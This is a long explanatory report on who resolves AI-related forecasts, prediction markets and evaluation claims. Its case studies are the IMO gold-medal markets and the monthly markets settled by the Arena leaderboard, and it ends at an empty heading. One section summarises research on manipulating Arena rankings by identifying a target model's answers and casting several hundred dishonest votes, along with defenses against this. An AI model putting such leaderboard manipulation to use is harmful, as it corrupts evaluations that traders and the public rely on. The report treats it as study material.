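# Who settles ground truth when AI safety forecasts and evaluations resolve

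## What it means to resolve a forecast or an evaluation claim

A forecast puts a probability on something that has not happened yet. People who forecast the progress and dangers of artificial intelligence often do so publicly on two kinds of website. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, they state a probability and are later scored for accuracy. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, they trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Trading on prediction markets registered with the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's proposal for new rules on such contracts, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

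Someone must rule on what happened before a forecast can be scored or a bet paid out. That ruling is the resolution, and the person, company, group or program that makes it is the resolver. Claims about AI evaluations also need a resolver, even when nobody is betting on them. When a company announces that its model answered 80% of the questions on a benchmark (a standard test), or that the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, someone has to decide whether the claim is true. If nobody outside the company checks, the company has resolved its own claim.

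### From wording to ruling

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as Yes and what counts as No. In the invented question "Will an AI lab report before July 1, 2027 that one of its models designed a new antibiotic without human help?", nearly every word needs such a rule. The question's writer has to decide which companies are labs, whether a post on an employee's personal account is a report, whether the molecule must cure an infected mouse or only kill bacteria in a dish, and whether a chemist who threw out half of the model's suggestions gave it help. Metaculus' *FAQ* compares the criteria to a legal contract, and the platform's administrators rule by the written text whenever they can. Metaculus defines "before" a date as earlier than the first moment of that date in Coordinated Universal Time, so a San Francisco lab that published at 6 p.m. on June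 30 would miss the deadline by an hour.

The criteria also name a resolution source, the website, dataset or body that will supply the evidence. A question writer might name the labs' own websites or accept any "credible source". Metaculus counts journalism, academic work and information from an authoritative source with specific knowledge of the subject as credible, provided there is no significant controversy about the information's correctness. A lab is plainly an authority on its own models, so the invented question could resolve Yes on the lab's word alone. That makes it a question about what a lab will publish, not necessarily about what its models can do.

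Suppose that in May 2027 a lab publishes a blog post about an antibiotic. Someone proposes that the question resolve Yes. Someone else objects that the lab's chemists chose which bacterium to target, and that this counts as human help. The resolver weighs the objection against the criteria and issues a ruling, which becomes final once the last chance to object has passed. Payment comes later. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) separates these steps. Resolution selects the outcome, settlement makes the payout enforceable against the money the market holds, and redemption is when a winner collects.

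Nechepurenko rebuilt the history of Polymarket's rulings from blockchain records and found that question creators had issued 1,549 clarifications of their rules, most of them after the formal request for a ruling but before anyone had proposed an outcome. The wording of a question can therefore change while people have money on it. People disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposed outcomes, about 1%. This low rate could mean that most questions are easy, or that few people check the outcomes.

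### Acquiring an outcome and validating it

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides resolution into outcome acquisition, which produces a candidate answer, and outcome validation, which determines whether that answer should become final. In the antibiotic case, acquisition means finding the blog post, checking it against the criteria and proposing Yes, while validation means considering the objection about the chemists.

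One party can both propose an outcome and check it. At Kalshi, an in-house team checks outcomes against sources named beforehand and a committee decides ambiguous cases, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Other platforms pay strangers to propose outcomes and have different people check them. A good check can catch a careless proposal, but there may be no later step to catch an error in the check. Liu and colleagues, who offer a layered protocol as a remedy, point out that where a vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct outcome for that system, even if a cheat controls the vote.

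The same distinction between outcome and validation applies to an evaluation. A company that runs a benchmark on its own model and publishes the score has an outcome. To validate it, someone else would need access to the model's answers and the grading rules, and the power to have a different score accepted in its place.

### What a wrong ruling does to a score and a payout

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who gave the antibiotic question 90%, the two possible scores are:

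- ruled Yes: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- ruled No: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

If the right answer was Yes, a false No worsens this forecaster's score by 0.80. It also worsens the score of everyone else who leaned towards Yes, so the effect on a ranking depends on how far the forecasters disagreed. If a second forecaster said 60%, a correct ruling gives scores of 0.01 and 0.16, and the first forecaster leads by 0.15. A false No gives 0.81 and 0.36, and the first forecaster trails by 0.45. That swing of 0.60 on one question moves the gap between their averages over 30 questions by 0.02.

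Gaps of that size decide who counts as the better forecaster. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accuracy) scored 0.081, a gap of only 0.02. The leaderboard's operators have since announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that even this gap has probably closed. When scores are this close, a few bad rulings can determine who ranks higher.

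Unreliable rulings also distort forecasts. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability of a Yes ruling, which can differ from the probability of the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event is 90% likely and expects the resolver to be wrong one time in ten, whether or not the event happens. The chance of a Yes ruling is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the forecaster does best by entering 82%. A reader who takes that figure as the forecaster's probability for the event will be 8 percentage points too low.

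Metaculus had a similar problem with a question about whether any prediction market would cause users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have shown that this had happened, but proving that it had not would have taken an impractical amount of research. The administrators' policy is to annul such questions, meaning they cancel them and score no one, even if the event occurs. Otherwise, forecasters who noticed that a question could not realistically resolve No would shift their forecasts towards Yes.

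On a prediction market, a false ruling moves money from traders who were right to traders who were wrong. A contract's price roughly reflects the probability of the outcome. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, explains that a price of $0.54 means about a 54% chance. Someone who buys Yes at $0.90 makes $0.10 if the ruling is Yes and loses $0.90 if it is No. For N contracts bought at price p, the profit is N(1 − p) or the loss is Np. If the ruling is a false No, the $1 payout goes to someone who bought No for about $0.10. The most a false ruling can move in this way is the open interest, the total value of contracts still awaiting payout.

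### Honest errors, manipulation and who stands to gain

A wrong ruling does not prove that anyone cheated. Liu and colleagues define a benign error as one that comes from a premature proposal, a technical failure or a good-faith misreading of the rules, and manipulation as an attempt to bring about an incorrect ruling. They reviewed 3,323 votes from before June 2026 at UMA, the protocol that Polymarket has used to settle its markets. Voters answered "Too early" in 1,792 of them (54%). The researchers treat these cases as honest mistakes of timing, which is probably right for most of them. But a "Too early" result doesn't show why the proposal was made, and someone trying to manipulate a market might well start by proposing Yes prematurely.

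Some disputes arise from the wording of the question. *SoK* gives the example of the Titan submersible. When searchers found debris from it, Polymarket traders disagreed about whether the submersible itself had been found. Both readings were honest, and further checking could not have established a single true answer.

Manipulation pays because losing contracts are cheap. Once the lab has plainly published its antibiotic, a No contract might sell for 2 cents. A buyer could pick up 500,000 of them for $10,000 and, with a false No, collect $500,000. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, writes the net advantage of this kind of conduct as

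V = G − K − D − X

where G is the expected gain, K the direct cost of the act, D the expected cost of detection and punishment, and X the cost of trading, since a large buyer pushes the price up. The danger lies in how these terms grow. G rises with every contract bought, while the price of swaying one resolver may stay where it was.

People other than the bettor may also have a stake in the ruling, meaning anything they gain or lose by it. Some bettors manipulate the source rather than the resolver. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, identified traders who held very short-term contracts on an asset's price and then traded the asset in the last moments to move the price that determined the payout. In such a case, the wrong person gets paid even though the resolver reports the source faithfully.

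A forecaster with no money at risk may still want a rank or a tournament prize, and in the example above a false ruling in their favor improves their score on a single question by up to 0.80. A question's author has less definite reasons to want a particular ruling, such as support for the opinion behind the question or avoiding the embarrassment of an annulment. Authors who can issue clarifications can bias the result long before anyone rules. On Metaculus, authors can no longer edit a question by the time forecasting opens.

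A lab can profit from a false ruling in either direction. A false Yes on "designed an antibiotic" helps it sell the model, and a false No on "can help build a weapon" lets it launch the model. Open interest doesn't include this value, so a ruling may be worth a great deal to somebody even if the market on it is tiny or doesn't exist. A grader whom the lab pays to test the model has a smaller interest of the same kind, because a favorable verdict makes the next contract more likely.

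Insiders can profit even when a question is resolved correctly. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, alleging that the engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on Google's annual list of most-searched people before the company published it (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, drawing on reporting by Wired, says OpenAI fired an employee over the use of confidential information on prediction markets. The data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI topics across 60 accounts. Thirteen new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser, all within 40 hours of its unveiling.

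Nechepurenko classes this as informed trading, separate from interference with the ruling and from conduct that changes the event. The distinction can be hard to draw, because an employee who decides when a blog post goes up could delay the antibiotic announcement until July 1 and turn a Yes into a No. Grantham-Philips notes that Polymarket's rewritten rules forbid trading both by people who may hold confidential information and by people who could influence the event.

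### Why AI questions are hard to settle

The evidence is often inside the company. Whether the model worked "without human help" depends on logs and laboratory notes that outsiders never see. *SoK* describes its closest parallel in a dispute among traders over whether a US strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility. The two governments gave different accounts, and no neutral party could get to the site. A question writer can avoid this problem by asking whether a lab reports the result. If no lab has reported it by the deadline, the question resolves No, and anyone can check that. But the lab then controls the evidence. Asking whether a model has achieved the result, reported or not, is closer to what people want to know, but it has the same defect as the $1 million question, because nobody outside can show that no model has done it.

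Benchmarks are the most popular way around private evidence, but they change. Their maintainers may correct faulty questions, add harder ones or change the grading, and then scores from January and December measure different things. When a source changes its method and the question's criteria do not cover the case, Metaculus accepts the new figures if the change is minor. If the change is substantial, the administrators generally go back to the old method or look for a similar source, and if neither works they annul the question. The policy is sensible, but someone has to decide what "minor" means, and that person may care about the result. Sources also stop publishing figures. A question about the average price of ransomware kits in 2022 relied on a Microsoft report, but Microsoft left the figure out that year and the administrators found no substitute.

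A question can also be hard to resolve because people define its terms differently. Metaculus gives the date of fusion "ignition" as an example of an underspecified question, because researchers define ignition in different ways. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is even less well specified. It means roughly a machine that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it. Two careful people can put 20% and 70% on "AGI before 2030" while agreeing on everything that will happen, because they mean different things by AGI.

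### Four designs

Platforms and companies have four main ways to organize a ruling. A single resolver, either a person or a company, reads the evidence and decides. With escalating dispute bonds, anyone can put money behind an answer, anyone else can put more behind a different one, and the side that turns out wrong forfeits its money. An optimistic oracle accepts an answer backed by a bond as true unless somebody disputes it within a set period, called the challenge window. Disputes commonly go to a vote weighted by how much of a cryptocurrency token each voter has staked. An expert panel hears the evidence and rules by its members' judgment. A language model or proof checker can do some or all of the resolver's work in any of these designs.

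## How wording decided the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad markets

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, three in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. At the July 2025 contest in Australia, a gold medal required at least 35 of the 42 points, and The Express Tribune reported that 67 of the 630 contestants won one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored exactly 35 by solving the first five problems.

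People had been forecasting an AI gold medal for years on Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, which uses play money. Although the news was the same for every market, one Manifold market resolved Yes within about a day of DeepMind's announcement and another resolved No a week later. On Polymarket, where people had traded about $1 million, Yes contracts ended up selling for a tenth of a cent.

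### Who graded the models

The Olympiad's grading process is called coordination. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025) explains from a coordinator's perspective that the organizers fix a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, and the coordinators then go through the scripts while each national team's leader represents its students. Joseph Myers adds in the thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025) that leaders are good at asking for points with little justification and coordinators are good at refusing them.

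According to DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), coordinators graded the company's answers by the criteria they used for students. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points, but this covered only the mathematics. A note at the foot of the announcement says the review did not extend to the system, the process or the underlying model. Dolinar also said on closing day that the IMO could not verify how much computing power a company had used, whether humans had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the result.

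Even the grading may have been looser than "official" suggests. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to judge scripts on the spot, without any formal agreement. Coordinators keep students' marks consistent by using confidential marking schemes and discussing the scripts with each other. The complaint is about AI companies in general, so it doesn't show that DeepMind's scripts were graded this way.

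OpenAI arranged its own grading. Alexander Wei, who led the work, announced that three former IMO medalists had graded each proof independently and agreed unanimously on every score. OpenAI therefore controlled both the acquisition and the validation of the outcome, but it published the proofs so outsiders could read them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) analyzed both companies' answers and found no logical gap in the five solutions. One participant in Jiang's thread could not follow OpenAI's terse prose and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was.

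Much of the anger at OpenAI was about timing. The company announced its score on July 19, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general at that party and reported that the jury and coordinators generally considered this "rude and inappropriate", because it drew attention away from the students. The coordinators wanted companies to wait at least a week. Myers also doubted that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed OpenAI's scripts.

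Willison (2025), a blog post, collects the two companies' later statements. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said DeepMind had delayed its announcement because the IMO's board had asked labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version.

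A third objection applied to both companies. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl called the gold medals "unofficial" and pointed out that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best script. The mathematician Terence Tao listed other ways to make the exam easier, such as giving contestants more time or withdrawing quietly after a failure. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. DeepMind had given its model solved problems and some general hints, and the model explored many solutions in parallel.

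These critics disputed whether a score from a company's own graders, under conditions nobody else had observed, counted as an Olympiad score. None of them pointed to a mistake in OpenAI's proofs. For anyone who had bet on the contest, whether the score counted depended on the resolution criteria.

### The Christiano–Yudkowsky forecast

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for something they could both forecast and settled on the Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the contest's hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

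Christiano proposed keeping score in bits, where one bit doubles the weight an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Christiano therefore had much more to lose than Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had not forecast quite the same thing. The IMO Grand Challenge, a project that set terms for an AI gold medal, required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and stood by his forecast that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano summarized both forecasts as being about an AI made before the Olympiad it attempted. The difference matters because solutions go online almost as soon as the July exam ends, so a model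 trained that autumn could have learned them.

In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later estimated that the forecast would have been 10% instead of 8% for a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late attempt, "we just weren’t predicting the same event". Both companies announced their scores within a week of the exam, so the difference between the versions mattered much less. One LessWrong commenter still thought OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the standards of the bet, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's version.

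### When a named person is the criterion

The Manifold market on this forecast attracted about 5 million mana in trading. It was to resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The market's creator thus left the definition of success to the two people who had argued about it.

Some traders disliked this. One called the pair "two random people" in a Manifold comment and complained that the rule favored Yes because one acknowledgment was enough. If each man had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a doubtful result, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which gives the complaint some support.

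Yudkowsky and Christiano also had reputations at stake on opposite answers. Yudkowsky stood to gain from a Yes resolution and could cause one by himself. An acknowledgment from Christiano would have been better evidence, because he would have been conceding the forecast. Yudkowsky replied to a question about edge cases on Manifold that the two would probably work out how the debate had settled and, hopefully, write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

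When a named person resolves a market, traders can at least ask that person questions. Around the start of 2025, traders argued over whether the market could resolve Yes if a new OpenAI model solved the 2024 problems. One trader said this would settle the bet "at least in spirit". Another, who had just bought 10,000 mana of No, quoted the words "built before the IMO". Christiano ended the argument by saying in the Manifold thread that only the 2025 contest would now count.

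Christiano's longer comment amounted to a private rulebook:

- The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit, and keep to the 4.5-hour limit for each day.
- It could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit.
- A company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won gold.
- If a company did not disclose its running time and the design seemed to need a great deal of computing, Christiano would assume it had gone over the limit.
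- An attempt within a week of the contest would get the benefit of the doubt on whether the company had adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

Christiano also expected companies to grade their own answers and planned to accept their conclusion if it looked defensible. The strongest complaint about OpenAI's score, that its own graders had awarded it, therefore mattered little in this market. The market's description did not mention his plan, so traders had to find it in a comment.

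The market's price was 45% in July, before the announcements, and about 93% soon after OpenAI's. The evidence for the final ruling is indirect. A LessWrong commenter later reported ranking among the market's top traders, with a profit of 106 mana from betting on a 2025 gold. That fits a Yes ruling, though a trader can also sell at a profit before any ruling. Some copies of the market page are labeled "resolved N/A" (an annulment) with the date December 9. That label cannot be a ruling on the July contest, because it was already there in the spring of 2025.

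### When the named source does not record the event

According to Accrue's market listing, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, Polymarket's version asked whether an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025. The rules named two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. The market would resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize by the deadline.

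The Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize were both poor guides to what happened in July. The Grand Challenge was for an open-source AI, and the AIMO Prize is a $10 million competition to encourage open-source models. OpenAI and DeepMind had used unreleased models, so neither company could win either award with them, whatever its score. Before the contest, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written in Jiang's thread that the "AIMO prize has nothing to do with IMO 2025". He was also nervous that "people might have lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether anyone had met the Grand Challenge.

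In July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) showed a 17% chance that someone would win AIMO's main prize that year, while Manifold's market on a gold medal stood at 45%. Given that difference, a Polymarket trader who followed the links in the rules had good reason to pay less for Yes than one who read only the title.

Someone holding Yes could still make a case after DeepMind's announcement, because the first sentence of the rules asked for a gold medal and the IMO's president had confirmed a gold-medal score. The rules said an award from either resolution source was enough for a Yes, but did not say one was required. Someone holding No could answer that the evidence had to come from a resolution source, and that neither source had declared a winner. No AI had received a medal either, since only human contestants can.

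The No side had the better reading of the text, because naming the two sources would otherwise have had no effect. Ruling by the question's intent would also have taken money from traders who had checked what the sources required. But ruling by its wording badly misled anyone who used the price as a forecast. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, recorded 929 traders in the market and a last run of trades with Yes at 0.1 cents and No at 99.9 cents, which a reader could take to mean a 0.1% chance that AI had reached the gold standard.

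Those prices are strong evidence of a No ruling, but they do not show when it became final or whether anyone disputed it. On Polymarket, a dispute can lead to a vote by token holders. Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had the same weakness, because its rules relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize.

Metaculus usually replaces a broken source with a similar one, but that would not obviously have helped here. The two sources had recorded a different achievement from the one in the market's title from the beginning, and neither had shut down or changed its methods. The question's writer could have avoided the problem by adding the IMO's own confirmation as a third source.

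### How single conditions changed the answer

Smaller questions on the same contest show how much one condition can affect the outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had loose criteria, and its Mathematical Olympiad option had resolved Yes by July 22. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had stricter rules that suited the event well. The AI had to solve the 2025 problems within human time limits and without the internet, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month. That deadline left time for grading but little time for a company to train on the answers.

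Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) added a requirement of public access and resolved No on July 29. In tests of public models by the MathArena project, the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved only one problem, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also mentions a professor's claim to have achieved a gold-medal performance with the same model by adding software around it, with no further training, though nobody had independently verified this. If the resolver had accepted the claim, the market might have resolved Yes.

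Two Metaculus questions that required the winning AI to be open-source or publicly available were still unresolved in October 2025: *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), with an estimate of August 2026, and *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). In *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a bettor borrowed the first question's criteria for a private bet, removed the open-source condition, and named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to rule if the two sides could not agree. Because the bet did not require an open-source model, the July results appear to have won it.

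The gold cutoff is also a condition, and it varies unpredictably from year to year. In 2024 DeepMind's systems missed the 29-point cutoff by one point, although they also needed experts to translate the problems and took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 the systems were luckier. Epoch AI notes that five of the six problems were rated easy to medium, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was so hard that no model found even the right answer. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals were a sign of better reliability but not of new mathematical abilities. Forecasters would therefore have learned less about AI progress from even a correct Yes than they had expected in 2021.

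### The 2026 Olympiad

A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote, each announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, where seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a set time, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organizers had received its answers for grading. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported Xiaohongshu's result as the first perfect score by an AI model. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models and announced an unofficial score of 42 for each.

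Polymarket had meanwhile opened a new market for 2026 with the same wording and two sources. In June, before the contest, Struct recorded trades at 82 cents for Yes. By August, after the perfect scores, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed Yes at between 15% and 22%. A commentary on the market page attributed the drop to the difference between solving the problems after the exam and entering the contest, which is open only to people under 20, but that difference already existed in June. Some traders may have bet on what AI could do and read the rules closely only after perfect scores didn't produce a Yes. With only about $10,000 traded, a handful of people could also have moved the price. The market runs until December 31, 2026, and under its rules the surest way to get a Yes is still an award from one of the two sources.

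## Markets settled by an AI leaderboard

Monthly prediction markets on the "best AI model" settle by the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on AI models. This source fits the markets' title much better than Polymarket's sources for the Olympiad did. Anyone can look up which model is in first place, so traders have little to dispute on settlement day. The main weakness is the ranking itself, which depends on strangers' votes and on which models AI companies choose to submit.

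### From a vote to a payout

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and then sees the names. Votes in Arena's other modes, where users know which models they are comparing, don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena fits the votes to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a score Q, and the probability that users prefer model A to model B is

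P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q_A − Q_B)/s))

where s sets the size of a point. On November 24, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,539 points and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,528, as DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports. If Arena's points are the same size as chess rating points, s is about 174, and users would choose Carbon over Argon only 51.6% of the time. A model can take first place on a very slight preference.

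Users also tend to like long answers with plenty of formatting. Arena can estimate that effect and subtract it, an adjustment called style control. The leaderboard applies it by default, but the monthly markets use the scores without it, so a company can win partly because its models write longer or better-formatted answers. Someone who opens the leaderboard and reads the first table is looking at the wrong ranking. Robinhood's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, a contract page, tells traders to check the "Remove Style Control" toggle. For December 2025, Polymarket ran a second market with style control on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*

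Kalshi and Polymarket both check Arena on the last day of the month, but at different times and by slightly different methods. The contract terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* set the check at 10 a.m. Eastern Time and use the Rank (UB) column. A model's rank in that column is one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically significant margin, so several models can share first place. Ties are broken by the highest Arena score, then the most votes, then the earliest release date. No model can be significantly better than the one with the highest score, so the top scorer always ranks first and the score decides the contest.

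Polymarket checks the leaderboard at noon. Its December 2026 rules also go by rank and then score, including the unrounded figures, and DeFi Rate notes that they exclude models marked "AutoEval". If two companies are still tied, the one that comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. This tiebreak is arbitrary, but traders know about it in advance and it requires no judgment.

If Arena is offline at noon, Polymarket waits for it to come back. The rules are less clear if Arena closes permanently. DeFi Rate's summary says the market would resolve to "Other", while the text of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* provides for "another resolution source" without naming one. Under that wording, someone would have to choose the source after people had placed their bets.

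### How the two platforms disagreed in October 2026

Each Kalshi contract is a bet on one model, while Polymarket's main monthly market is a bet on which company owns the winner. In October 2026, a Google model finished first and Polymarket's Google contract paid out. None of the three models Kalshi had listed for the month won, so all its contracts resolved No. Every Kalshi contract also resolved No in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket.

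| Month | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $0.5 million | Google | $36.3 million |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.2 million | Anthropic | $22.5 million |
| July 2026 | none | $1.7 million | Anthropic | $8.2 million |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $0.2 million | Anthropic | $3.3 million |
| September 2026 | none | $0.3 million | Anthropic | $4.2 million |
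| October 2026 | none | $0.1 million | Google | $4.2 million |

Neither platform made a mistake in these months. Kalshi's contracts did not cover every model that could win, and labs keep releasing new ones. Polymarket has also run markets on named models, but Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* shows that Polymarket put all unlisted models under an "Other" option, so some contract always pays.

Adding up Kalshi's prices for every Claude model doesn't give a forecast of Anthropic's chance of winning, because Anthropic might top the leaderboard with a model that isn't listed. The results could also differ if the lead changed during the two hours between the checks.

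Traders bet a lot of money on a ranking made from free votes. DeFi Rate's monthly figures for August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million in trading volume on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so the open interest, which limits how much money a false result could move, was probably much smaller.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

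Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested whether dishonest voters could change such a ranking. They used an offline copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. For most of the models they tested, they could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether the model had written a given answer, so anonymity would do little to stop a dishonest voter from voting for or against a chosen model.

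About a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the order. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. At the bottom of the table, where models had fewer genuine votes, 381 dishonest votes raised one model by four places. Casting the 696 votes required about 45,000 prompts, because Arena picks the models and most pairs would not include the targeted one.

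Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at about $440 under conditions that favor the attacker. Their simulated attacker recognized the target 95% of the time, voted only after recognizing it, and faced no defenses. The real Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and software to detect malicious users. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on further defenses, including logins and reCAPTCHA tests. They expect these to make an attack much more expensive, but acknowledge that nothing would stop someone who could afford to hire enough real people.

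They also tested a defense in which Arena would add random noise to its published scores. This could catch attackers who copied the public ranking to look like ordinary voters. But more noise also scrambles the order of the models, so a market that settled on the noisy scores could pay out on the wrong company even if nobody cheated.

The simulation used the 2024 leaderboard and left out Arena's defenses, so it doesn't show what an attack would require today. Huang and colleagues argue that a company could promote its own model far more easily than an outsider could, because it knows much more about how the model writes. A bettor with no connection to any lab would have to work harder, but could profit from the market regardless of which company benefited.

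### Publishing only the best score

A company can raise its leaderboard rank without false votes. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. Singh, Nan and colleagues argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies used this to test many versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers analyzed more than 2 million comparisons made between January 2024 and April 2025, according to The Decoder.

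Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes then reduce the excess, to about 5 points once the votes behind the original score make up a quarter of the total.

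Arena, then called LMArena, accepted that this effect exists but disputed its size. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as votes accumulate. The response also fairly pointed out that the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of random variation themselves. But first and second place were 11 points apart in November 2026, so even an effect of the size Arena estimated could decide a Kalshi contract if a new model arrived shortly before the check.

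Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of a model to the real Arena and got different scores. LMArena replied that the scores, 1,069 and 1,054, had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can discard its low scores can use noise to get a higher published score.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed its data. Arena showed some companies' models to users much more often than others', and 61.4% of the data went to developers of proprietary models. The paper found that training on Arena data raised a model's results on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model. LMArena objected that results on Arena-Hard are weak evidence of how people vote. It also said it showed the best models more often in order to give users a better experience, and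 that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

Both sides had a stake in this argument. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which makes models that Arena ranks, and LMArena noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the labs on its leaderboard. That gives it a reason to please those customers, though it doesn't show that Arena favors them. Its decisions about testing, sampling and retiring models all affect the ranking.

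Cohere's researchers wanted Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and limit the number of versions, but Arena chose disclosure instead. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several versions anonymously and withdraw them. If one of those models is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Testing of a model that is already public can't be stopped, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. DeFi Rate's list of exclusions for Polymarket's December market does not include preliminary scores, so a model could apparently win while its score was still marked preliminary.

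### Knowing the result and being able to change it

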